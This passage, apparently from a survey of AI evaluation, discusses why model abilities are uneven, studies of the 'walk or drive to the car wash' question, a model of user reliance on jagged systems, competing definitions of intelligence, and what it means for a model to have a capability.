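The objection is right about what J measures, but the distance from people is useful to know because it affects how well people can judge a model's ability. An employer who meets a good mathematician can safely assume that she can also read a clock and follow a simple instruction, since these abilities go together in people. The same assumption about a model can be badly wrong, and J roughly measures how unreliable such assumptions are. It would be a mistake to read a high J as a defect in the model or a low J as a sign that the model works the way a person does.

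### Practice on tasks that a program can check

The most common explanation for uneven ability is that models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores their attempts. If this is the main cause, models should be best at tasks that a program can check, and should get better at a new kind of task soon after developers build a way for them to practise it. They should improve most slowly at work that only an expert can judge, and only months later.

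The results from autumn 2026 mostly fit this pattern, with exceptions such as the low success rate of OpenAI's agents on code for running models. But tasks with automatic checks also tend to have clearer instructions and many published worked solutions, so the pattern alone can't show that reward is the cause. Morris and colleagues suggest that training by reward may increase jaggedness because it pushes a model towards specific goals, but they haven't tested this. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with rewards for a family of checkable tasks and one without, and compare them on all other tasks.

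In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Ioannis Tsiokos (2026) ran a very small experiment of roughly this kind. He trained small neural networks on an artificial game in which he could calculate every correct answer. In each round, the network sees four weights placed in five slots and has to give the probabilities for what kind of board will come next. Those probabilities depend only on the total weight in the first slot and on a hidden on/off setting left over from earlier rounds.

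After training, Tsiokos used a simple classifier to try to recover each slot's total from the network's internal state. It recovered the first slot's total 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. The networks had learned the arithmetic needed for the prediction and little of the rest. Adding up the second slot is exactly as hard as adding up the first, so a person who could do only one would seem very strange.

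The trained networks also had weaknesses at the task they had practised. Their average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were wrong by about 0.25, as much as if they had mistaken one of the two hidden settings for the other. A test built from typical games would have barely detected these failures.

Some errors remained even when Tsiokos gave the networks the exact totals, so incomplete arithmetic explains only part of the problem. He also notes that nobody has yet tested whether the result holds in larger systems. Few skills are as irrelevant to a language model's training as the second slot was to this game, because the model learns from so many kinds of text.

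Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, propose a more general version of the idea. They treat training as a limited budget of adjustments to the model's weights. Abilities that quickly lower the training error receive most of the budget, and the others stay weak unless they rely on the same internal mechanisms as the favoured ones. Their proof assumes that an ability grows roughly in proportion to its share of the adjustments, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They report no experiments.

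The theory makes predictions that a developer could check. An uneven budget early in training should predict uneven abilities later, and adding an explicit objective for a neglected skill should restore it. Making a model larger with the same narrow objective should raise scores without removing the unevenness.

### Gaps and habits in the training data

A model's abilities could also be uneven because its training text covers some subjects much more than others. There are many worked solutions to school algebra and far fewer records of how a good manager decided which of two projects to drop. If so, success on a task should depend on how much similar material was in the training text, and adding more material on a weak subject should help. Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different pre-training data might make a model's abilities more even, but again they don't test this. Outsiders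 can rarely check this explanation because the largest developers don't publish their training data.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* reports some indirect evidence from asking models to compare things, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models often had figures accurate enough to answer correctly but gave answers that contradicted them. Three features of the question influenced their answers: how well known each thing was, which one came first, and which words tend to occur together. For the smaller models, a simple formula based only on these features predicted the models' answers better than their own figures did.

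This result supports the idea that habits in the training text shape a model's errors, since a river's fame and the words that accompany its name both reflect what people write. But the model had the relevant fact and didn't use it, so the result doesn't support the simplest version of the idea, in which a model fails because it never saw the fact. Larger models, with 32 billion parameters, selectively used their numerical knowledge, so the problem may lessen with size.

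### Weak perception

When a model misreads a clock, it may have failed to locate the hands, or it may have located them correctly and worked out the wrong time. A single score for clock reading can't separate these errors. If perception is the problem, the model should succeed when given the positions of the hands in words. A single score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles has the same limitation, because a solver has to perceive the grid before working out the rule.

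Moravec's observation makes weak perception a plausible cause. But weak perception can't explain why models fail text-only questions, such as the multiplication problems GPT-5.2 gets wrong and the best-known easy question of 2026, which is a single line.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four leading models that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company called Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. On a single attempt, 42 recommended walking, and only five answered correctly ten times out of ten.

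The question mentions a short distance, which suggests walking, but doesn't state that the car has to be there. Li and colleagues studied this conflict in seven models with public weights. They scored each model by log p(walk) − log p(drive), where p is the probability the model gives each answer, so a positive score means that the model favours walking. Six of the models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from 2.2 to 13.8. The lowest average corresponds to odds of about nine to one for the wrong answer. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving every time.

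To find out which words produced the answer, the researchers replaced one phrase at a time and measured how much the score changed. In one version, they changed the distance from 100 metres to 100 kilometres, or the goal from washing the car to buying a coffee. In the six models that got the question wrong, changing the distance moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal.

That ratio depends on the replacement wording. Setting the distance to 100 kilometres is an extreme change, while making the goal buying a coffee is a mild one. When Li and colleagues used vaguer phrases, such as "not far from my home", the ratio in the same six models ranged from 1.2 to 19. They therefore treat it only as a ranking. The distance mattered more than the goal in all six models under every method they tried, but how much more is uncertain.

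A further experiment, which gives stronger evidence, varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. A model that took account of the car would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, but all seven models' car wash scores fell with distance much as their coffee shop scores did, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. Qwen3-32B, for example, first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop, so the need to bring the car had some effect on its answer but did not determine it.

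GPT-OSS-120B's score depended on distance in the same way, but the model answered correctly because the score started low enough that it still favored driving. So a correct answer to the car-wash question is weak evidence that a model has taken the car into account.

Models do better when the cue is weaker or when somebody states the requirement, as expected if the cue misleads them. Li and colleagues gave 14 models 19 everyday scenarios, and average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. In a separate test, stating the requirement helped most for models that often missed it, by up to 16 percentage points. Adding an equally long clause that drew attention to the scene without stating the requirement made almost no difference, so the gain came from the content of the clause.

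The same failure appears with other kinds of cue. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded each with numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the models did so in less than 30%. These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until a strong model failed, then kept the ones that worked best.

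Wu and colleagues' more informative finding is that models often mentioned the problem and carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44.0% of all cases. When they asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the misleading task, the models could often supply it. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the task suppresses it. This is convincing for the cases they examined, in which the models had already mentioned the problem. It is less clear that the knowledge was available when a model calculated an answer without objecting.

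### When the requirement isn't there

Surface cues can't be the whole explanation either. A model that always recommended driving would score perfectly on every version of the car-wash problem. To detect this, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by only a few words. The hidden requirement applies in only one scenario of each pair, so the right answer is reversed in the other. Human raters confirmed the correct answer in every case. Li and colleagues measure success by selectivity, which is the rate at which a model picks the demanding option when the requirement applies, minus the rate at which it picks that option when the requirement doesn't.

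The ten models tested in July 2026 respected a requirement that applied in 92–100% of cases for most kinds of requirement, but in only 73% when an object had to be present somewhere, as with the car. GPT-5.4 did so in 47% of these cases. Yet the models also chose the demanding option in 19–28% of cases where nothing called for it. The visible cue pointed to the correct answer in those cases, so it can't have misled them. Perhaps the models have picked up a general preference for the cautious option, or have learned that short questions of this sort tend to be tricks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

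Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car-wash question wrong in all 20 attempts when asked directly. When instructed to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering, it was right 85% of the time. Telling it about the user's car and where it was parked raised accuracy only to 30%. Setting out those four things added no facts about the car, so this apparent cure must have helped the model use something it had already learned.

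The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that with the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score over 100 attempts and named the requirement in every answer. Inside the longer instructions of a commercial product, they worked in at most 30% of attempts. This drop when more text is added is itself a good example of uneven ability.

Both of these studies used only a question whose right answer is to drive. Li and colleagues used their paired scenarios to test three kinds of instruction on four models. One was to list the necessary conditions first. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable gain in selectivity, of about four percentage points. Listing conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's answers where a requirement applied, but made it choose the demanding option about five points more often where none did. An evaluator who tested only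 questions where a requirement applied would have reported that the instruction did no harm.

### Why users misjudge an uneven model

Whatever causes the unevenness, a user has to decide whether to rely on the AI's next answer. Gans, an economist, built a mathematical model of this decision, which is hard because the user lacks some of the relevant information. He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points on the line. Between those points it estimates, and its estimates get worse the further a task is from the nearest such point.

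He illustrates this with a bridge whose planks rest on pylons. Half the spans are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A random point on the bridge is more likely to fall in a long span than a short one, because the long spans take up more of the bridge.

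In the full version of the model, the known points fall at random with an average density of λ. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but the average gap around a randomly chosen task is twice as long, 2/λ. Gans assumes that correct answers drift randomly along the line, so for a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X. This error is zero at the ends of the gap and largest in the middle, and it averages X/6 over the gap. A user with a randomly chosen task therefore faces an expected squared error of (2/λ)/6 = 1/(3λ). Using the average gap of 1/λ instead would give half that.

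A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones has to accept all of them or none. Gans gives each answer a value of 1 minus its squared error divided by q, where q is the error the user can tolerate. q is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and small in work such as medicine. Relying on the model blindly is worthwhile only if q is at least 1/(3λ). At that level, blind use has an average value of zero. But if the same user could see how reliable each answer was and skip the bad ones, Gans's formulas give an average value of about 0.34, roughly a third of a perfect model's value. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from the user knowing where it is weak.

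The consultants in the 2023 experiment were much like Gans's blind users. If they had known that the business case lay in a gap in GPT-4's abilities, they could have used the model for the product tasks and worked on the case without it.

Gans's argument also explains how a better model can keep surprising people. If developers double the number of pylons, the spans on his bridge shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and every crossing is safer. The traveller still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Average error halves, but its relative unevenness stays the same.

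An average misleads users in the way Gans describes only if the evaluator samples too many tasks from areas the model knows well, which is a weak point in his argument. A benchmark of tasks drawn at random from users' own work would give the right figure of 6.8 metres. Gans also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about popular subjects that are well covered in the training data, they will meet fewer large gaps than he predicts. His model includes no data to show which is closer to the truth. Because its gaps are random, it also leaves out lasting weak spots such as clock faces, though he notes that an extended version could include them.

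Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways, because success on one task is weak evidence of success on the next. When a new model comes out, users may have to start over before they have found most of the old model's gaps.

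## Definitions of intelligence and what each would have an evaluator measure

People often take skill at hard mathematics as a sign of general intelligence. To decide whether that inference is fair for an AI system, an evaluator needs a definition of intelligence that covers machines. Researchers have proposed dozens, four of which are precise enough to compare. Depending on which of the four they use, an evaluator would measure reward in simulated worlds, efficiency of learning, a profile of human mental abilities, or rank among people.

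### Reward across all possible environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, and it returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number recording how well the agent is doing. The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is

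Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ. Every environment limits this total to 1.
- E is the set of all environments that obey this limit and that a computer program could simulate.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

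Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves the environment's weight, so a game with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be a wrong answer on the usual intelligence test.

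Legg and Hutter's measure gives a higher score to a system that does fairly well in many environments than to one that excels in only a few. They compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The simple program ranks higher because it can exploit an easy pattern in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. They are less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

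Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that requires proving that a program is the shortest one. The proof would mean running all the shorter programs to rule them out, but some programs run forever and no general method can tell which. The result also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure length. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but a few bits can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A earns the full reward in one game and nothing in another, and agent B does the opposite. If the two games take 10 and 13 bits to describe, A's score is eight times B's. In a language where those lengths are swapped, B's score is eight times A's. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple reference machines, but say they have no elegant solution.

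An evaluator could approximate the measure by generating random programs, treating each as an environment, running the system in a large sample of them and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a related, computable quantity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is still not straightforward.

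The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights. A preference for simple explanations may help an agent guess how its environment works, but that doesn't mean simple environments should count most when a hospital or law firm chooses a system.

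### Efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and the ability to learn is useful elsewhere. But a developer can give a machine the same skill by programming it in or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Chollet's example is a table that stores situations from a video game with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough entries, such a table could play any given video game well, but it would be no better prepared for a different one.

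He also points to OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years in training and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving aside the averaging over different courses of training, each task contributes

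value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. "Value" is how much the evaluator cares about the task. "Priors" are the share of the solution that the system contains before training, and "experience" is the new, relevant information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. "Generalisation difficulty" runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system's initial state and the simplest program that handles the training examples leave unexplained. If they already contain the whole solution, the difficulty is 0 and the task counts for nothing.

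Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.8 units of experience, so its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The second learns less from each unit and needs 3.8, so its score is 0.5/(0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. On this task the second system is a quarter as intelligent as the first, although someone who used both only after training could not tell them apart.

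Chollet's quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. As a substitute, he made a benchmark of 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then produce the partner of a new grid exactly, including its height and width, in at most three tries. To keep priors equal, the puzzles use no language and rely only on knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet withheld 200 of the puzzles so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

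In 2019 François Chollet believed that no existing machine learning technique could make real progress on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had verified scores of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. The human group in Morris and colleagues' jaggedness example averaged 64.2%, so the best systems now score well above ordinary test-takers on these puzzles. Scores have also risen steeply on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format released in 2025.

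These scores show that AI systems can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, which is more than looking up a stored answer. They don't show how efficiently the systems learned to do so, since two systems could both score 98% after very different amounts of training. The score is the share of puzzles solved, which measures skill in Chollet's terms but leaves out the priors and experience that his formula divides by. The benchmark limits the number of examples within each puzzle but can't limit a model's training data, which may include the 800 public puzzles and many others like them.

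Chollet also predicted that people would be able to teach a system with human-level scores a wide range of everyday tasks from a handful of demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. The evidence so far is mixed at best. OpenAI's comparison table, published with GPT-6 Astra, lists Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, yet the model fully completed only 3% of the office projects in AA-Briefcase. This doesn't refute Chollet, because those projects test much more than learning from demonstrations and are scored severely, but it does show that a near-perfect puzzle score isn't enough to predict success at office work.

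*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, raises the possibility that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. That objection applies to the benchmark more than to the definition. The interactive test that Chollet sketched in 2019 would match the definition more closely. In that test, the solver asks for new examples, and its score is the amount of feedback it needs. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is interactive, though GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it depending on the scaffold.

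### A profile of human abilities

Other researchers start from what psychologists have learned about people. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory comes from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who do well at one memory test tend to do well at others, the method groups those tests under a shared ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version with three layers: general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

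Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used this theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They left out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate abilities. This gave them ten abilities, each counting for 10 points out of 100.

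| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

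Developers have since replaced both models, so the totals now mainly illustrate the method. The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 improved greatly at mathematics and reasoning, but neither model could store new information for later, such as an address a user had mentioned earlier in the day.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the kinds of task that belong under each ability, with examples, and let evaluators use the best tests available instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means two careful evaluators may give the same model different totals.

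The equal weights are also a choice. Doubling the weight of memory storage and shrinking the others in proportion would lower GPT-5's total to about 51%. Leaving out images, sound and speed, as a buyer who works only with text might, would raise it to about 63%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice of average can change the total substantially. A geometric mean, for example, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of 0 because its memory score is 0.

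Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. A developer can make up for missing memory by putting a long record of earlier work into the model's input, or make up for unreliable recall by adding a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these poor substitutes, but whether an evaluator should count them depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole system. If a product reliably looks up a customer's address, the customer has no reason to mind that the model inside it stores nothing.

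A deeper problem is that the theory groups abilities by how they vary among people. A person who can follow a film can nearly always remember its plot the next day, but a model may be able to do one without the other. The list is a sensible guide to what people can do, but a machine's abilities may not divide the same way.

### Performance crossed with generality

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind, sorts systems by performance and generality. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes these definitions.

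*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, lists the upper levels. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The lower levels are "Emerging" AI and, at Level 0, no AI. A system can also reach any of these levels in a narrow field. For example, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso narrow AI.

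To place a system on this scale, an evaluator has to test skilled people and the system on the same tasks and decide which tasks count as "most". That decision can change the rating. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the scale put the AI systems of about 2024 at "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the rating as "Competent" narrow AI. A chatbot could fit both descriptions if it wrote short essays as well as a typical skilled adult but did worse at most other work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which builds on the scale, existing tests lack both the breadth and the robust human comparisons needed to place systems on it.

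The division into narrow and general is also coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for treating generality as something a system either has or lacks. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. These degrees would help distinguish a programming agent that can also do research from one that only writes code.

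### The definitions applied to four systems

The differences between the definitions are clearest when an evaluator applies them to systems that are good at something in an unusual way.

| System | Reward across environments | Efficiency of learning | Human ability profile | *Levels of AGI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Close to zero | Zero | About 1% | Level 0 |
| Table of every answer to one test | Close to zero | Close to zero | High on those questions, low on new ones | High but narrow |
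| Slow learner that becomes expert | Depends on when rewards arrive | Low | High, with points lost for memory | Expert |
| Superhuman at mathematics, misreads clocks | Unknown | Depends on how it learned | Full marks for mathematics, some lost for vision | Superhuman in a narrow field |

Most of the definitions easily exclude the calculator. It never learns, and Hendrycks and colleagues would give it roughly one point, for quick arithmetic. Excluding it is harder under *Levels of AGI*, because one of the paper's principles is to assess performance rather than the process behind it, and a calculator is better than anyone at long division. Evaluators can place it at Level 0 instead of in the superhuman class only by judging how it works.

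The table of answers tests whether an evaluator could use a definition to detect memorisation. Chollet's definition passes, because it takes into account that the developer supplied the whole solution in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues would detect it by rewording the questions. Legg and Hutter would give the table almost no credit, since one test is a tiny part of all possible environments, but a much larger table could score well. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an impossibly large table that could hold a convincing conversation, and argued that it would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a huge table. A buyer may well agree, provided that the table also covers future questions.

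These definitions differ most clearly in how they rate a slow learner. Chollet's definition rates a system lower the more experience it needs to learn a skill, while *Levels of AGI* ranks it by what it can do now. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the result depends on how many rounds are counted. In an example of theirs, one agent earns a reward of about 0.9 per round from the start, while another earns 0.2 for 80 rounds and 1.0 after that. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the slow one is ahead after round 640. A company should therefore prefer the slow learner for ten years of identical work, but the quick one if its work changes every month.

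The best systems of 2026 resemble the mathematician that can't read clocks. The profile of Hendrycks and colleagues gives at most ten points for mathematics. GPT-5 already had all ten in 2025, so a system that solved far harder problems could score no higher. If it misread clocks, it would lose at most part of the four points for visual perception. A single total would therefore show neither the strength nor the weakness. Legg and Hutter's formula is no more helpful, because nobody knows how much weight to give environments that contain clocks.

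### Should evaluators stop using the word?

These disagreements suggest that evaluators might do better without the word "intelligence". The argument runs as follows.

1. Experts disagree about what intelligence is, and their definitions rank the same systems differently.
2. People who buy, use or regulate an AI system need to know how well it does particular tasks under particular conditions.
3. A list of tasks, conditions and results contains everything that a test has established. Calling the system intelligent adds no further finding.
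4. The word misleads people, because they expect a machine's abilities to go together as a person's do.
5. Evaluators should therefore drop it and report on tasks.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* makes a different claim, about what researchers should aim for. Someone could give up AGI as a goal and still find it useful to call one system more intelligent than another.

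Disagreement about a definition is a weak reason to abandon a word. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness, which also has no agreed formula. A runner and a weightlifter can be fit in different ways, and coaches may argue about which tests to use, but an employer who hears that someone is fit still learns something about whether that person can carry boxes all day. The word is useful because different physical abilities tend to go together in people.

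The claim that the word "intelligence" misleads people has some indirect support. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the business case it got wrong expected its ability to extend further than it did. But its fluent answers and success at other tasks might have led them to the same mistake even if nobody had called it intelligent, so changing the vocabulary of evaluation reports might not do much to prevent such mistakes.

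According to Chollet, measuring skill at particular tasks tells buyers what they need to know only if they know those tasks in advance. If a company wants a machine only to play chess, its skill at chess is the right thing to measure. A company that wants an assistant for whatever comes up next year can't list the tasks yet, so it needs to know how well the assistant handles new ones.

The best reply to the argument is that a list of results covers only tasks someone has already tested, while almost every decision to use a system is about tasks nobody has tested. Suppose an agent has processed 200 invoices correctly, and the next one comes from a new supplier with a different layout. To expect another success, the company has to assume that this invoice is like the others in the ways that matter. Even grouping these events as "processing invoices" assumes that success at some predicts success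 at the rest, so an evaluator who refused to generalise could only publish a record of past events.

The "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet discusses, supports the reply. It shows that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Good results on some problems therefore imply nothing about others unless the evaluator assumes that the problems have something in common, and a notion of general ability is one such assumption.

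The reply shows that evaluators need some general notion, but not that they need a single quantity called intelligence. Narrower abilities, such as reading charts or following long instructions, might predict success on a new task just as well, and are less likely to make people expect a human pattern of strengths. Human intelligence tests became accepted because they predicted other things, such as how well people do in education. Chollet admits that he had not shown that ARC had similar predictive value when he released it.

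Evaluators could find out by experiment whether a general intelligence score is worth reporting. They would give many systems a varied set of tasks, calculate a general score for each system from the results, and use that score to predict how the system will do on tasks left out of the calculation. They would then compare those predictions with a simpler guess, such as the system's result on the most similar task already tested. If the general score predicts better, it adds useful information and should be kept. If the simpler guess does just as well, the evaluator can report the task results without a measure of intelligence.

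## What it means for a model to have a capability

An evaluator who avoids the word "intelligence" and reports only on tasks still has to decide when a model counts as able to do a task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) developed a definition by starting with the simplest possible test and fixing its flaws. In that test, the evaluator asks the model one question under one set of conditions. The model counts as having the ability if it answers correctly and as lacking it otherwise.

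They apply the test to an imaginary man called Kevin, who has to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The evaluator hands him one forgery, Kevin calls it a forgery, and he passes.

### Lucky guesses and bad light

A single correct answer may be a guess. To illustrate this, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could in principle produce any text that a language model produces. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and one of them is "57", its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" will start with the right number about once in 100,000 attempts. Someone who saw only a successful attempt might wrongly conclude that UNIFORM can add.

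A claim that a model has a capability needs evidence that the model succeeds reliably over many questions. The reliability required depends on the capability, since a single success at producing hate speech may be enough to cause concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of training by reward, counts a task as feasible for a model only if its chance of success reaches a threshold δ, which separates stable capability from lucky guesses. Someone still has to choose δ to suit how the model will be used, and a hospital will want a higher threshold than a hobbyist.

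A single failure proves just as little. Kevin may know his vases but fail because he is distracted or the room is badly lit. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity and performance as observable behaviour, so bad light affects Kevin's performance but not his competence.

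An unhelpful prompt can hide a capability that a language model has. Many models do better when the prompt lets them write out intermediate steps, although their weights stay the same. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other causes of a wrong answer, such as ambiguous wording, randomness in generation or a grading program that misreads the reply. It treats one wrong answer as an observation, and as a diagnosis only when the model also fails similar questions.

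*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI tests need an explicit theory of capability, describes a model from educational testing that assigns a probability to each kind of error. Someone who has mastered the skills a question requires answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Someone who hasn't mastered them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of guessing correctly.

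Suppose s is 0.1, g is 0.25 because there are four options, and the evaluator initially gives the model a 50% chance of having the skill. A correct answer multiplies the odds that it has the skill by 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, which raises the probability to 78%. A wrong answer lowers it to about 12%. Either answer alone leaves substantial doubt, but five correct answers to independent questions raise the probability to 99.8%.

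### Right answers by coincidence

A model may succeed at a task by luck or fail at it because of bad conditions, so a natural definition is that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin believe that most machine learning researchers already use this definition, but they argue that it still counts models as having abilities they lack.

Kevin might correctly classify every vase in a collection because he has seen them all before and memorised which are forgeries. That shows he can recognise vases. Or he might be sorting them by condition, if the damaged ones in that collection all happen to be fake. In both cases, he would be reliable only on that collection.

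A user can produce the same effect in a model by telling it to answer 57 whatever the question, then asking for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't done any addition. A longer test would expose this, because only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57. A prompt that includes the right answer to every question is harder to detect. The model can reliably give the correct sum by repeating what it was given, so by the ordinary definition it can add.

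The calculation with slips and guesses also fails if a model memorised all the questions and their answers in training. The chance of a correct answer without the skill, g, is then close to 1. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by about 0.9, so even a perfect score is no evidence of the skill.

### Success when the model is "trying"

To exclude these coincidences, Harding and Sharadin borrow an idea that philosophers have used since the early twentieth century, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. In their version, roughly, a model can do X if and only if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X, across questions, whenever it "tries" to. A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. The definition does not depend on whether the model has intentions.

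An evaluator can't ask a model whether it was trying, so they propose a behavioural test with two parts:

- The output changes when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task. If 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, a model that is adding should give a different answer.
- The output stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't matter. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should get the same answer as "What is 23 + 34?"

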